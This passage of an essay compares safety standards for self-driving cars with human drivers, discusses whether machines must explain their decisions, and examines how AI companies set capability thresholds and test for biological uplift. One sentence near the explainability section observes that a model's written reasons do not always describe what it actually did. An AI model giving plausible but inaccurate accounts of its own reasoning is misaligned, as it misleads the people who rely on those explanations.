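If careful drivers cover 90% of the miles and have 60% of the crashes, their crash rate per mile is two thirds of the average. A car that crashed 20% less than average would then beat the average driver but fail the British standard.

Britain's draft principles call for any comparison to use data on British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, but Waymo explains that nobody records how many miles such people drive. Before releasing software, Waymo tests how well the software avoids collisions compared to a sober driver whose eyes are on the hazard. That driver is closer to the one the principles describe, but the test doesn't produce a crash rate.

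Even so, Waymo very probably meets the higher standard on the streets where it already drives. Its injury-crash rate is 18% of the average. If careful drivers cover 90% of the miles, they would match that rate only if they were in about 16% of the crashes, which is hard to believe, especially since careless drivers run into careful ones. This doesn't show that another company's cars would meet the standard, or that Waymo's would on different roads or in different weather, such as on wet roundabouts in Britain.

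### How good is good enough?

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, simulated American road deaths under many assumptions about how quickly self-driving cars would spread and improve. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them at 10% saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more.

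Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and machines could do a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 10 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 90. If the better cars are five years away, waiting for them instead of using the first kind would mean 50 more deaths. The number would be higher if early use also helps engineers improve the cars.

An early start can lead to more deaths than it prevents if it does lasting damage. Suppose the first cars kill a child, the public turns against them, and the government bans all driverless cars for a year just as the better ones arrive. The ban leads to 90 deaths, more than the early start prevented. The argument for starting early therefore depends heavily on how people would react to a machine that is only slightly better than they are.

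The British government reasons much as Kalra and Groves do. It rejected a standard higher than that of a careful driver, partly because nobody could define one and partly because extra requirements would delay self-driving cars, which might save lives. Some respondents to its call for evidence still thought the careful-driver standard too low. They pointed out that machines don't get tired and can detect more than people can, and that the public already expects far more of trains and aircraft than of drivers.

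One good reason to require self-driving cars to be safer than the average driver is that careful drivers may switch to them. With the shares in the earlier example, a careful driver has two thirds of the average crash rate. If she switches to a car that is 10% safer than average, her risk rises by about a third. Total crashes fall only if enough bad drivers switch too. This is a strong argument against using the average as the bar, and the British standard largely addresses it. People also commonly reason this way on weaker grounds. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, found that people want self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver partly because they believe they are much better than average themselves.

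Some respondents worried that a machine, because it varies less than people do, might be "consistently wrong" in certain situations. All the cars would share the fault, and an average crash rate could hide it, as KataGo's win rate hid its weakness. But a company can correct every car overnight, which no one can do with human drivers. The worry is therefore a better reason for close monitoring and a power to suspend the cars than for requiring a lower crash rate.

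Driverless cars could also make roads safer overall while shifting risk onto some road users. If they saved 100 people in other cars but killed 10 more cyclists, total deaths would fall, but cyclists would have a fair complaint. The draft principles rule out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

Public trust is the most important reason for a stricter rule under Kalra and Groves's own way of counting. The consultation cites research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that making the cars safer than careful human drivers could significantly raise public support. If a stricter rule brought in many more passengers, it might save more lives despite the delay. Nobody has measured that trade-off. It has become less pressing for Waymo, because an 82% cut in injury crashes would satisfy even a 75% rule, if deaths fall in proportion. A newcomer with two million miles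 of driving has too little data to make that claim.

### Must a machine explain itself?

A car could meet any of these standards without anyone knowing why it brakes when it does. The British draft leaves explainability out of the safety principles, on the ground that other rules should deal with it. In other areas, the law already requires more of machines than of people. The European Union's data protection law gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". That right does not apply when a bank manager refuses a loan on instinct.

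John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, think this kind of demand can go too far. People's decisions are also opaque, often even to the people who make them, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers showed. We accept a judge's account of what she believed and was trying to achieve, without asking how her neurons produced the decision. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this explanation from the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a machine's decision needs the same sort of explanation, such as "your income was too low for this loan", and that a description of its inner workings would be neither necessary nor very useful. Requiring one could keep out a tool that decides better than people do.

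Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) argue in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that machines should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. They apply this double standard to automated transport.

The higher standard of explanation can help engineers find what to repair after a crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An everyday explanation would be that the car failed to predict that she would move into its path. That is true, but it doesn't identify the faults in the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict where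 she was going. The system had also not been designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

Zerilli and colleagues could reply that investigators look inside ordinary cars after a crash too, and that they do this for product safety, not to justify a decision. That seems right, and it suggests the two sides are largely talking about different audiences. A person who has been refused something needs reasons she can check and dispute. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that giving her the algorithm would not be enough. She was entitled to understand how her data had been used, and it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. This is close to what Zerilli and colleagues recommend. But the explanation had to describe what was actually done,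 not just sound plausible, and a model's written reasons don't always do that.

Regulators and engineers need more explanation from a machine than from a human driver, because what they learn from one car applies to every car with the same software. Explanations are also easier to get from a machine, since investigators can rerun a program with one detail changed, while a driver can only try to remember. The UN rules take advantage of this by requiring each automated vehicle to record safety-relevant data. A higher standard is easy to justify for these vehicles, because it takes little effort to meet and can prevent another crash. The case is much weaker where a program must be less accurate to be explainable. If such a program misses a tumour that a more accurate one would have found, explaining the error does not help the patient.

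### Human level as a danger sign

A driverless car that reaches human-level performance can qualify for a permit, whereas the safety rules that AI companies write for their own models can impose restrictions starting at that level.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated a model's biological and chemical capability "High" if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice meant anyone with a basic technical background. The next level, "Critical", included enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar threshold for helping people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. For AI research, the policy's test was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

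In the biological thresholds, the novice and the expert are the people whom the model might help. Many tests measure something else, namely whether the model by itself outscores experts. The quantity that matters is closer to this:

extra successes = number of people who try × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

A model can beat every expert on an exam and add little to a person's chance of success, because the hard part is laboratory work or because a search engine would have supplied the same facts. A model that scores below the experts can still be dangerous, since raising a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% means 20 more successes if 1,000 people try.

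Evidence from 2025 shows how far the two measures can diverge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) put practical laboratory questions to virologists, who averaged about 22% in their own specialities with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. That summer, a randomised trial gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the central steps, compared with 7% of those with only the internet (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

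The trial shows that an expert-beating exam score can't replace a human uplift study, which tests what people achieve with the model's help. It offers no reassurance about today's much stronger models or about experts who use them. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, so companies will keep using exams as an early warning. A high score is a reason to run an uplift study, while a low score may be enough to rule out a danger if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance.

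*STREAM (ChemBio)* would make these inferences easier to check. It asks developers to give details of any human baseline, or a reason for not having one, and to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It also asks what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong and how long they had to study the results before release. It criticizes companies for describing models as above the human average without making clear how expert those humans were. It also notes that OpenAI changed a published laboratory test from multiple choice to open-ended questions, so the original human scores no longer apply.

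STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A company could follow it fully and still set the wrong threshold. For example, it might restrict a model only once the model outscores professors, even if the model had already tripled a second-year student's chances of success.
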